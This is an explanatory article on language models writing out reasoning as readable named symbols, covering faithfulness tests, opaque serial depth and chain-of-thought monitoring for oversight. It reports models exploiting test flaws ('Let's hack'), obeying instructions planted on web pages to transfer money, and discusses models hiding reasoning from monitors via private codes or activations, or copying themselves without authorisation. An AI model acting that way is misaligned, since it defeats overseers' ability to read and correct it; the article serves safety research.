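# Externalised reasoning: having language models write out named symbols that can be read and edited

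## What does it mean for a model to write out its reasoning as named symbols?

Externalised reasoning is reasoning that a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes out in readable form on the way to an answer. Most of it is ordinary prose, but some has a stricter form in which each intermediate result appears as a named symbol. A named symbol is a short string with a stated meaning, such as the name of a step, a variable or a value. Anyone with a text editor can read and change these symbols, while studying the numbers inside the model's neural network takes special tools and access to the network. Researchers disagree about whether the symbols also show how the model reached its answer.

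### Tokens, forward passes and activations

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. To choose each new token, the model runs its whole network once over the text so far, which is called a forward pass. The network is a stack of layers. At each token position, every layer computes a vector, a long list of numbers, from what the layer below computed at that position and earlier ones. These vectors are called activations. The top layer's vector at the last position is used to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token based on these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts the next pass.

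Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this loop as

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where Sₖ is the text after k passes, M is the model and ⊕ means appending. On their account the text is the only thing that persists from one pass to the next. Working systems do keep some activations in a cache to save time, but the model could recompute all of them from the text. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person in a room with a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds, and who can read the board and add one word before each reset. Such a person would write down intermediate results. They would not write down every calculation, and they might use a private shorthand.

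A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its answer and then takes as input when it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example in which a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. Asked for the answer directly, the model gave 27. When the prompt included a worked example, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

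A trace is the whole written record for one problem, whatever its format. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (Zhu, Wang and Sui, 2025) writes the probability that a model with a chain of thought produces a trace z and an answer y to a question x as P(z|x) · P(y|x,z). The second factor allows the answer to depend on the trace but doesn't require it to, so a model could write z and then work out y from x alone.

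### One carry, written three ways

Suppose a model multiplies 3773 by 6821 by the school method and has reached the line 3773 × 20. At the second digit from the right it needs 7 × 2 = 14, so the digit is 4 and the carry is 1. It could write that result as:

- an English sentence: "Seven times two is fourteen, so I put down the four and carry the one."
- a named step with inputs and outputs: multiply_digit(7, 2, carry_in=0) → digit=4, carry_out=1
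- a reserved token: R41, an invented label here for one of a set of tokens that a developer has added to the vocabulary for reasoning

All three are discrete because every token comes from a finite list. A carry of 1 and a carry of 2 are different symbols with nothing between them, whereas an activation can change by any small amount. All three are also written out, so they join the text and become input to the next pass.

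They differ in naming. In the named step, "carry_out" has one meaning that somebody stated in advance, and a short program can find its value and check it. The English sentence uses familiar words but has no fixed place for the carry, which might appear as "carry the one" or "plus one", or not at all. R41 has no definition to look up. It gets its use from training, and a person would have to work out from the model's behaviour that it goes with digit 4 and carry 1.

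Zhu and colleagues trained a small model on formats close to these. Their full version of the step reads "7*2=14, digit 4, carry 1". A compressed version drops the words and keeps the numbers, so a reader can identify the carry only by its position. Another version replaces the step with a special token that looks the same at every step. The digit and carry are stored in a vector of 20 numbers attached to the token, so their values are not written out. A researcher can also give the name "carry" to a pattern in the activations that the model never wrote down.

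### Reading, editing and faithfulness

Reading a trace means taking each symbol at its stated meaning, so a reader who sees carry_out=1 concludes that the model is working with a carry of 1. An experimenter can also edit the trace by replacing part of it and letting the model continue from there. If the experimenter changes that carry to 3, a model that uses the written value should get 17 instead of 15 at the next digit, and 77,460 instead of 75,460 for the line. If the model still writes 75,460, it was not using the written carry, even though a reader could understand it.

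Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a test much like the one above. If the model depends on a step, changing that step should change the output predictably. The paper distinguishes faithfulness from validity, which means that the steps are correct and consistent with one another. Wei and colleagues looked at 50 problems that a Google model had answered correctly and found the written reasoning sound in all but two. This is good evidence of validity, but it doesn't show whether the model used that reasoning to get its answers.

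Even a successful edit does not show what a symbol means to the model. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program adds 10 to each value when writing it, giving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and subtracts 10 when reading it back. The numbers are readable and the program uses all of them, so editing the 24 would change what follows. But a reader who took the 24 to mean twenty-four would be wrong, because it stands for 14. The size of the edit's effect would not reveal the added 10 either, because raising the 24 by one has the same effect as raising an unshifted 14 by one. Whether a symbol is readable, whether the model uses it, and whether it means the same thing to the model as to the reader are therefore separate questions.

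Researchers can also read and edit a model's activations. To read them, they train a probe, a small classifier that extracts one piece of information, such as the current carry. To edit them, they use activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another run to see whether the output changes. As with written symbols, information can be present but unused, and *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) cautions that finding it with a probe does not establish that it plays any part in what the model writes. For this reason, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, place little confidence in probing alone and more in methods backed by causal tests.

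### From scratchpads to oversight

Writing out reasoning as named symbols predates the current fashion for writing it as prose. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) attributed the failure of large models at long addition, even when those models could write programs, to the single forward pass, whose fixed number of layers allows the same amount of computation for an easy sum as for a hard one. To fix this, they trained models to write the intermediate steps into a "scratchpad" before the answer. In their example, 29 + 57, the carry is a named symbol because its digit follows the label "C:".

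Nye and colleagues trained models on sums of up to eight digits and tested them on nine and ten. Models without a scratchpad failed completely on the longer sums, while those with one did better the larger they were. They also had a model predict the output of short Python programs by writing a trace, which lists each executed line followed by the values of the variables. On small synthetic programs, the fine-tuned model got 41.5% right with the trace and 20% without. But after training on only 374 human-written tasks, the model that answered directly got 10% right, compared with 5% for the one that wrote a trace. Reading the scratchpads also helped the researchers spot common errors and revise the format.

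Wei and colleagues replaced code-like steps with English, and used eight worked examples in the prompt instead of training. With this prompt, the largest model they tested, Google's PaLM, set a record on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Models much below 100 billion parameters did not benefit. The gain disappeared when the prompt asked for the reasoning after the answer, which suggests that the model was using what it had already written. Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought an "interpretable window" on the model's behaviour, but said that fully explaining the underlying computation remained an open question.

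Surveys still distinguish scratchpads from chains of thought. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a scratchpad as a workspace where later steps reuse stored results, and a chain of thought as a sequence in which values appear but nothing manages them. Mechanically, both are tokens that the model appends and rereads. Levy and colleagues think the scratchpad metaphor is misleading, because people use scratch paper to supplement their memory, and the model has no such memory between passes.

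These techniques were meant to get more right answers. In August 2022, Tamera Lanham proposed using them for supervision in a post titled *Externalized reasoning oversight*. A model would write out its reasoning, and an overseer would check the reasoning as well as the answer, to catch a plan to deceive before the model acted on it. Lanham wrote that this would require tests of whether written reasoning is authentic, models that pass those tests, and tools to oversee what the models write. Lanham also pointed out that people can edit the reasoning as well as read it, which makes causal tests possible, and warned that training a model against its overseer might teach it to hide messages in innocent-looking text.

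The first condition proved hard to meet. In July 2023 Lanham announced two papers from the AI company Anthropic under the title *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They found that models sometimes ignore the reasoning they have written, depending on the task and the size of the model.

### Prose and formal languages

By 2024 the phrase had spread to general works on AI safety. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe, uses the term "externalized reasoning arguments" for arguments that a system cannot reason suspiciously without writing it down in language people understand. It rates such arguments as practical but doubts that they will scale, because a more capable model might do that reasoning within a single forward pass.

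*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) divides the field by the language the model writes in. People can read natural language without special training, but it can mislead them. If a user hints at a wrong answer, a model may adopt it and give plausible reasons that don't mention the hint. A complete account of complex reasoning may also be too long for anyone to check, while a short one may omit the part that mattered, and better training would not obviously remove this trade-off.

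In the formal variant, the model writes a program and a computer runs it to get the answer. Every construct in a programming language has an exact definition, and the program specifies completely how the answer is computed. Anwar and colleagues found this method narrow in scope. It suits mathematics and other tasks that people can specify formally, but it is hard to apply to open-ended questions. The model must first translate an open-ended question into a precise one, and that step reintroduces the ambiguity of natural language.

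Named steps such as "digit 4, carry 1" fall between the two. They have stated meanings and a calculator can check them, but no computer executes them. The model itself writes the next line, and may or may not use the carry when it does. Anwar and colleagues point out that imposing a structure on reasoning does not guarantee that the model respects the meaning its designers intended. The named steps a model is trained to write can therefore be checked like a program's, but unlike a program's, they may not be what produces the answer.

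### How researchers use the term now

Recent authors use "externalised" in different ways. Nwadike and colleagues define externalised reasoning as any reasoning with observable intermediate steps, including text, symbols and records of the tools a model has used. They consider it valuable for evaluation because outsiders can inspect a trace even when a company does not share the network. Levy and colleagues write about externalised state, and argue that researchers should decode the tokens as a working memory before trusting them as an explanation.

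Others treat externalisation as a design goal. The forum post *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* contrasts it with "neuralese", reasoning that stays in the activations. In *A transformer architecture alteration to incentivise externalised reasoning*, Pavlova, Koroliuk and colleagues (2026) let a model stop a forward pass early and rewarded it for doing so, hoping that reasoning it could no longer do internally would move into the text. In a small model, the average share of layers in use fell modestly, from 98% to about 95%, while accuracy on the test questions rose. They did not test whether the written reasoning became more faithful.

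The most influential recent statement of this idea is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), written by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Its "externalized reasoning property" combines two claims about current models. On sufficiently difficult tasks, a model has to use its chain of thought as working memory, and people can by default understand what it writes there. The first claim is based on the network's architecture, and the second on habits that models learn from human text. Korbak and colleagues add that the property might not hold for future models, and that even where it does, some of the important reasoning may not be written down.

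## Why would written symbols show what a model computes?

People who read traces to oversee a model rely on an argument with three premises:

1. Tokens are all that persists between forward passes.
2. One forward pass can do only a limited number of steps in sequence, so a longer computation has to go through tokens.
3. The tokens keep their ordinary meaning, because the model learned them from human text.

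If premises 1 and 2 are true, a model that solves a long enough problem must be using something in its trace. Premise 3 would allow a person to understand it. All three are roughly right for standard language models, but they support a weaker conclusion than they first seem to.

### What passes from one token to the next

In the formula Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ), the only input to the model M is the text so far. Sampling makes the choice of token partly random, but Levy and colleagues treat the random seed as another input, so for a given seed the text determines everything the model does next. They add that a state serves the next step and need not describe how the last one was done. If the whiteboard in their comparison shows 15, the person may have added 14 and 1 or multiplied 3 by 5, and the next round can go ahead either way.

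In a plain-language version of the paper, Levy and colleagues complicate the picture by having the person reread the board from the start before each ten-second round. The person tries to predict every word, which reconstructs the mental work behind it. Similarly, when a language model chooses a new token, its layers can read activations at earlier positions, including results that it worked out there but never wrote down. The key-value cache (KV cache) saves the model from recomputing these activations.

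Suppose the model again computes 3773 × 20, but writes only the digits of the result, from right to left, without the carries. To choose the digit 4, it computes 7 × 2 = 14, and might compute the carry of 1 at layer 10. At the next digit, layer 11 can read that carry from the earlier position and add it to 14 to get 15. The carry has then moved from one pass to another without appearing in the text. Premise 1 still holds, because the model could recompute the carry from the text, which still contains 3773 and 20. But this shows that a text can be a complete state for the model without naming the carry.

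Unwritten results can move in only one direction. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, call them "depth-frozen". When a standard model computes layer ℓ at position t, the earlier results it can draw on are those from lower layers:

{(t′, ℓ′) : t′ < t and ℓ′ < ℓ}

A carry computed at layer 10 is available only to layer 11 and above. If the model works out its carries one after another without writing them down, each one uses at least one layer, so a 40-layer model that computes its first carry at layer 10 can compute at most 30 more. Writing a carry down removes this limit, because the written token enters at the first layer and every layer can use it.

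### How much a token can carry

A token can carry much less information than an activation vector. With a vocabulary of 100,000, one token conveys at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits. An activation vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers has 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, as much as about 3,900 tokens. The forum post *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, which takes a similar comparison from the forecast *AI 2027*, lists this loss of information among the reasons developers might abandon written reasoning.

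The raw bit count overstates how much a model can use. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, froze a language model and adjusted a single input vector until the model could reproduce a given text from it. Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, reproduced texts of up to 1,568 tokens with over 99% accuracy, but it could have guessed many of those tokens without the vector. By the paper's measure, the vector supplied about 4,900 bits, about 7% of its nominal capacity. A follow-up, *Progressive Cramming* (2026), found that the limit depends on the model that reads the vector, and that a text packed this way does not preserve the model's abilities on other tasks.

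Activations still hold much more than the text at the same position. *KV-PRM* (2026) proves that the cache is denser than the text by a factor of at least order d/log|V|, where d is the length of the vector and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The proof assumes that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. This result is compatible with Levy and colleagues' claim that the cache carries nothing beyond the tokens, because recovering the cache from the tokens requires running the model. A person reading the trace has the tokens but not the forward passes, and would need a far longer text to get the same results.

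It is unclear whether a narrow channel helps that person. *13 Arguments* suggests that little of value may be lost if tokens divide the space of vectors into the categories that matter. A narrow channel also forces the model to select what to send through it. But Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, mention a theoretical argument that it might encourage a model to pack hidden information into each token, though they are unsure how strong the argument is. Developers can also widen the channel. Wang and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model that feeds the top layer's vector back in with each token, which adds less than 1% to the computation in a pass.

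### How far one pass can get

Complexity theory, the study of the resources needed to solve problems, formally supports premise 2. The results concern transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, provided the circuits can grow wider.

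Transformers can solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that T written steps are enough to compute anything a circuit of size T can compute. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that if the number of steps can grow polynomially with the length of the input, transformers can solve exactly the class P, the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

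These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they are little help in predicting when a particular model has to write out its steps. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) places multiplication in TC⁰, so a network of fixed depth could in principle multiply numbers of any length without writing down any carries, if it were wide enough.

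The same paper bases the advantage of written steps on a widely believed conjecture that TC⁰ differs from a class called NC¹. Problems in NC¹ need a depth that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. A standard example is tracking five objects through a long series of swaps. A network can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 swaps. A model with a few dozen layers might therefore not need to write anything down.

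Problems that seem to have no such shortcut support the premise better. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives the example of planning a series of actions with uncertain results, which circuits of logarithmic depth cannot solve if widely believed conjectures are true. The example is relevant because a model's plans are much of what overseers want to see.

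### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, wanted a figure for particular models. They represent a network as a circuit, a diagram of simple operations joined by wires that never loop back. Each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. The depth of a circuit is the number of operations on its longest path from input to output. Many circuits compute the same function f, so the depth of f is that of the shallowest:

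Depth(f) = min over C of ( max over P in C of Length(P) )

Here C is any circuit that computes f, and P is any path through C. The size of C may be at most polynomial in the network's number of parameters, because otherwise a huge lookup table would make any function look shallow.

Next, someone has to mark certain points in the computation as readable. In an ordinary language model these are the tokens of the prompt, the chain of thought and the answer. For each readable point u, let fᵤ be the function that computes u from the readable points that feed into it. Then

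Opaque serial depth = max over u of Depth(fᵤ)

This is the longest stretch of sequential computation with nothing readable on the way.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and then sets a negative result to zero. That makes a depth of 2, and since the four units work in parallel, they count only once.
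- In the second hidden layer, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1), adds the products in pairs and then adds the two sums (2), and sets a negative result to zero (1). That makes 4.
- The output multiplies and adds in the same way, which makes 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 operations. If the network runs ten times, each time taking its previous output as input, the longest path through the resulting circuit has 90 operations. But if a person can read every output, the opaque serial depth is still 9.

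For Google's Gemma 3 models, with all tokens marked as readable, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated these upper bounds at the longest text each model accepts:

| Model | Layers | Opaque serial depth, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The length of the text hardly matters. For the smallest model the bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so going from 1,024 tokens to 32,768 raises it only from 4,450 to 4,490. The number of layers matters a great deal. Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with L layers and vectors of length d:

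L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17)

With 100 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, this comes to 8,200. Doubling the length of the vectors raises it to 8,600, while doubling the number of layers instead raises it to 16,400.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also used an automatic calculator, which gives bounds for Gemma 3 about 28% higher than the ones they worked out by hand. They applied it to a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. The bound was 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which has about as many active parameters. They conclude that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower, but the comparison is loose because their model had 28 layers to Gemma's 48 and they assumed a text of only 512 tokens.

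These figures depend heavily on what counts as one operation, and none of them is a number of reasoning steps. When Sheffield and colleagues count any function of two 32-bit values as one operation, they get 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B instead of 4,490. *13 Arguments* counts only large operations such as matrix multiplications, and gets 470 for Qwen3-235B, from 94 layers with five operations each. Depth also doesn't measure how much work each operation does. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one path includes 12,200 operations that only rescale groups of 16 numbers. Sheffield and colleagues consider these operations incapable of any dangerous hidden reasoning.

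The measure is more useful for comparing designs under one convention. Among openly available models with a written chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000. They expect depth to grow by about 22% a year if past trends continue. A change of design could increase it much more. If a model passed itself unreadable vectors instead of tokens for 1,000 steps, its depth would be 1,000 times that of a single pass, or almost two million for Gemma 3 1B. Letting early layers read what late layers cached at previous positions would make depth grow with the number of tokens, even if the model still wrote text. For a model that reads and writes a lasting memory in unreadable form, Brown-Cohen and colleagues could not set any bound on depth in terms of layers and tokens.

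### Which intermediate states can a person read?

All these calculations take for granted that a person can read the tokens, which is where premise 3 comes in. A model that has to predict what people write after "carry the one" does best if it uses "one" roughly as they do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the result a natural language prior. They expect an intermediate state to be readable if training pushed it towards text that people wrote or approved of, and if little else in training pushed it elsewhere. On this basis they rank six kinds of state, roughly from most to least readable:

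1. The chain of thought of a model that developers trained only to imitate text and follow instructions. Both kinds of training favour ordinary language.
2. The drafts of a text diffusion model, which produces a whole passage at once and revises it in steps. Developers usually train each single step to imitate text.
3. The chain of thought of a reasoning model. Developers also reward these models for completing tasks, which favours any tokens that help, readable or not.
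4. Blends of tokens, in which the model passes on its probabilities for many tokens instead of choosing one. They are still based on ordinary tokens, but there is much more to read at each step.
5. A continuous chain of thought, in which the model feeds vectors back to itself. A person might be able to decode these if they stay close to the vectors for ordinary tokens, but probably not if training rewarded only their usefulness.
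6. Ordinary activations, which no part of training pushes towards language.

The models best known for long written reasoning rank third. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think that imitating text has so far shaped these models' chains of thought more than reward for completing tasks has, but that much more training with this reward could change that. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models drifted away from legible English when they were rewarded only for their results.

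Sheffield and colleagues propose a stricter rule, based on where the tokens come from. A symbol counts as readable only if the model first learned it by imitating material that people understand, or if someone gave it an individual meaning, such as marking the end of a text. Developers also must not have added other symbols to the output or retrained the model to treat its tokens as a different type of data. Under this rule, "carry_out=1" counts as readable and the reserved token R41 does not, although both are discrete and visible on the page. A trace of a thousand reserved tokens would count as one opaque stretch, a thousand passes long. The rule also excludes blends of tokens, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept.

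Sheffield and colleagues wanted a measure that developers could determine before training a model, so their rule still counts a chain of thought as readable even if later training makes it incomprehensible. A low value on this measure therefore doesn't mean that anyone can follow the chain of thought.

The program that adds 10 to every Catalan number shows that a private code can work. Whether a model would develop one is partly an empirical question. Levy and colleagues suggest that training on human text may discourage elaborate codes, because they depart from that text or take extra computation, but they leave the question open. One test is to replace the steps of a trace with paraphrases. If the model was using only the steps' ordinary meaning, it should do as well as before. Sheffield and colleagues point out that this test can miss some codes. A model that used "good" to mean "bad"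 throughout would pass, though they think a model is unlikely to stumble on a sophisticated code of that kind. And if the paraphrasing is infrequent, a model could reason in code for a while and then state the result in plain words, which the paraphrase would preserve.

### Having to write and tending to write

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a trace may be informative. The model may be unable to do the task without writing out some of its reasoning (necessity), or it may tend to write its reasoning out even when it doesn't need to (propensity). Premises 1 and 2 support only necessity. A model that can multiply 7 by 2 within one pass may still write "14" because the texts it learned from do so, and it could lose that habit without getting worse at multiplication.

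Much of the success of reading traces may depend on models' habit of writing down their reasoning, even when the task doesn't require it. Models that exploit a flaw in a test have written "Let's hack", and models that fell for instructions planted on a web page have written that they were transferring money because the website told them to. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of this writing the tasks required. Existing tests of faithfulness don't distinguish reasoning written out of habit from reasoning the task required. A model might stop writing down important steps if long traces are penalised or if it knows someone is reading. So when a task doesn't require written reasoning, an innocent-looking trace is weak evidence that the model is safe, although an incriminating one is still useful.

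A model is less able to avoid writing out its reasoning when the task requires it, but fewer cases meet that condition. Sheffield and colleagues hope that these include many of the most serious ones, such as a model setting up an unauthorised copy of itself inside a company, since the model would have to develop and revise its plan over many steps. Korbak and colleagues also think that harms involving planning ahead and avoiding detection are likely to require written reasoning. They add that some dangerous actions need little reasoning, and that fewer tasks will require writing as models learn to do more within a single pass.

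### If every premise holds

Suppose that all three premises hold without exception, and that a task needs at least 100,000 sequential operations by Sheffield and colleagues' method of counting. Gemma 3 1B can do at most 1,954 between one token and the next, so it needs at least 52 stretches of computation and must pass through written tokens at least 51 times. If the trace has 2,000 tokens, it follows that 51 of them carry something the model needs, and that a person can understand those 51. We can't tell from the argument which tokens they are, or whether the other 1,949 are needed or understandable.

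The figure of 100,000 is also made up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how to put an upper bound on what a model can do in one pass, but the argument also depends on a minimum for what the task requires, and nobody has worked that out for something like planning a cyberattack.

Even a person who found the right tokens would see the results of the computation but not the method. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a diffusion model whose first draft reads "The answer is 8" and whose second reads "The answer is 7". The drafts show that the answer changed but not why. A chain of thought usually does include reasons, because models imitate human texts that include them, but the limits on a forward pass don't guarantee this. Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could write out a harmless part of its reasoning and keep the incriminating part in its activations, even on a hard task.

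The argument establishes even less about a single named symbol. When a model multiplies 7 by 2 and writes carry_out=1, both digits are still in the text, and the model can easily multiply them again in one forward pass. All three premises can therefore hold even if the model ignores the carry it wrote.

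## How is a model made to write named steps, and what can then be checked?

Language models usually reason in prose, so a developer who wants steps such as multiply_digit(7, 2, carry_in=0) has to ask for them in the prompt or train the model to write them. A short program can then check whether the model wrote every required step, copied values accurately from one step to the next and did the arithmetic correctly.

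### A program with the code left out

*Watch Your Steps* (Cohen and Cohen, 2024) introduced a method called Program Trace Prompting. The prompt looks like a Python program with the code removed. Each kind of step has a stub that gives its name, the types of its inputs and output, and a one-line description. The prompt also contains a few sample traces. Given a new question, the model has to predict the trace that the program would print.

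In one task, the model judges whether a sentence about sports is plausible. For "Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown", the trace runs roughly as follows:

- analyze_sentence("Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown.") → ("Santi Cazorla", "scored a touchdown.")
- sport_for("Santi Cazorla") → "soccer"
- sport_for("scored a touchdown.") → "American football and rugby"
- consistent_sports("soccer", "American football and rugby") → False

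No program runs when the model gets a new question. A programmer could not write sport_for as ordinary Python, because it would have to recognise any athlete and any phrase about a game, so the model generates the output from what it learned in training. To produce the sample traces, Cohen and Cohen wrote a "mock" program for each task, which looks up the answers in a small table and so works only on the examples in the prompt.

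Cohen and Cohen tested the method on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 varied tasks that are difficult for language models, using one of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models. Accuracy averaged 86.4%, compared with 85.5% for the ordinary chain-of-thought prompts they had based the steps on. The new format helped significantly on three tasks and hurt on two. Accuracy rose from 73.7% to 87.9% on multi-step arithmetic but fell from 53.3% to 40.0% on recognising shapes from drawing commands. On a subset of six tasks, four of the five smaller, openly available models scored 9 to 13 points lower with program traces than with prose.

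The Sonnet model never invented a step name, and 99.3% of its calls had a matching return value. Those values were of the right type 98.6% of the time. A program could therefore split nearly any trace into steps and examine them one by one.

With separate steps, a person can also tell where a wrong answer came from. Cohen and Cohen read every trace that led to a wrong answer on 30 questions per task (11.7% of the traces). In 77.8% of these they found a local error, meaning a step that returned a wrong output, such as "rugby" for Santi Cazorla. In the rest they found no wrong output, but the model had combined the steps incorrectly. For instance, sport_for returned "soccer" but the model passed "rugby" to consistent_sports. A program can find this kind of copying mistake by comparing two lines, but recognising that a step returned the wrong sport takes outside knowledge.

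More than 80% of these non-local errors came from three tasks. The errors were more common in tasks where the sequence of steps varied a lot from question to question (a correlation of 0.51), but their frequency was almost uncorrelated with the number of steps (0.04). Cohen and Cohen suggest that in these cases the model had inferred the wrong procedure from the examples.

### Does a step use only its stated inputs?

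A Python function works from the inputs it receives, whereas a language model can also draw on everything earlier in the text. Cohen and Cohen call a step modular if its output depends only on the step's name and stated inputs:

P(Yᵢ | Fᵢ, Xᵢ) = P(Yᵢ | F₁…Fᵢ, X₁…Xᵢ, Y₁…Yᵢ₋₁)

Here Fᵢ is the name of step i, Xᵢ its inputs and Yᵢ its output. The left side is the model's probability of an output given only that step, and the right side is the probability given the whole trace so far.

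The format makes this testable because the model can run one step in isolation. The prompt ends with a single call, such as sport_for("scored a touchdown"), instead of a full question. Cohen and Cohen tested 16 steps this way, all with correct outputs that a Python function could compute. The model got 91.0% right when it ran the steps alone and 97.5% within a trace. It did worse alone on ten of the steps and better on none, which suggests that the rest of the trace helped it somewhat.

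To find out which steps were getting this help, they used the following procedure:

1. Take a finished trace and choose a step.
2. Run that step alone, so that the model has only its inputs.
3. Put the new output into the trace, delete everything after it and let the model write the rest.
4. Over many questions, compare the new traces with the originals on correct answers, number of steps and sequence of step names.
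5. If they differ, cut the original traces at the same point and let the model continue without any change to the output. If this also alters the traces, the test is inconclusive.

Cohen and Cohen first tried forcing modularity on a step they had deliberately broken. They removed the first input from consistent_sports, which left it only one sport to compare. Accuracy was 98.4%, compared with 97.4% for the intact version, because the model could still find the missing sport earlier in the trace. When they ran the broken step alone, its output agreed with the original only 56.8% of the time. Yet 97.4% of the final answers were still correct, so accuracy alone would not have revealed that the step's output had changed. The model had often added a second consistent_sports step, which it completed using the full trace, and the average number of steps rose from 4.30 to 4.65.

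Cohen and Cohen tested seven steps in algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and sorting. They judged one step non-modular and another likely non-modular, while the results for three more were inconclusive. They also tested 25 steps in 12 language tasks and found two that were clearly non-modular, both from a task about translation errors. Accuracy did not reveal any of these cases. The test can show that a step is non-modular, but a step that passes might still fail with more data.

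A step can be guaranteed to use only its inputs if ordinary code runs it instead of the language model. In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026), a coding model gets a step's stub and recorded examples of its inputs and outputs, and writes a Python function to do the step. The function may decline a difficult input, and the language model then handles it. The method keeps a function only if it rarely gives wrong outputs on examples held back for testing.

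### Training a model to write the steps

Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, trained a model to write program traces without samples in the prompt. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model with about seven billion parameters, in two stages.

Leng and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen to imitate traces from two Claude models. They obtained the traces with Program Trace Prompting, on BIG-Bench Hard, mathematics problems and medical calculations. They then used reinforcement learning, in which Qwen wrote eight responses to each problem and training made the better-scoring ones more likely. A response received one reward for a correct answer and another for the right format.

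The format reward used regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. They can detect that a line has the form of a call with a return value, but not that the value is wrong or that the model has skipped a step. Leng and colleagues point out that training will reinforce a flawed trace if it happens to end in the right answer. The model is therefore rewarded for writing something in the form of a trace and for answering correctly, but not directly for any connection between the two.

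For comparison, Leng and colleagues put the same base model through both stages with ordinary prose reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Named steps | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Medical scores based on rules | 43.2 | 38.4 |
| Medical formulas | 83.6 | 75.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90.9 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 75.2 | 77.0 |
| Average of six tests outside the training mixture | 51.0 | 51.5 |
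| Average of all ten tests | 59.9 | 59.1 |

The advantage comes almost entirely from the medical calculations. Part of it may be due to different training examples, because the structured model learned these calculations from Claude's traces and the prose model learned them from the solutions that came with the data. The safer conclusion is that a small model can learn to write named steps without becoming less accurate overall.

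### The cost of a format

Without such training, a model may get more answers wrong when it has to write in a fixed format. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, asked ten models to answer in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. When only the prompt requested the format, all six openly available models did worse on average on mathematics, science and logic questions than in free prose, by 0.9 to 6.6 points. Adding software that blocks any token that would break the format caused a smaller further loss. The three newest of the four closed models lost nothing on average when only the prompt requested the format.

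*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) found losses in closed models too, when a task was close to the limit of the model's ability. On hard competition problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% in either prose or JSON, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% in prose to 52.5% in JSON. Much of Haiku's loss came from its longer responses hitting a length limit, but GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with four times the usual length limit. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, a difference of seven answers out of 133.

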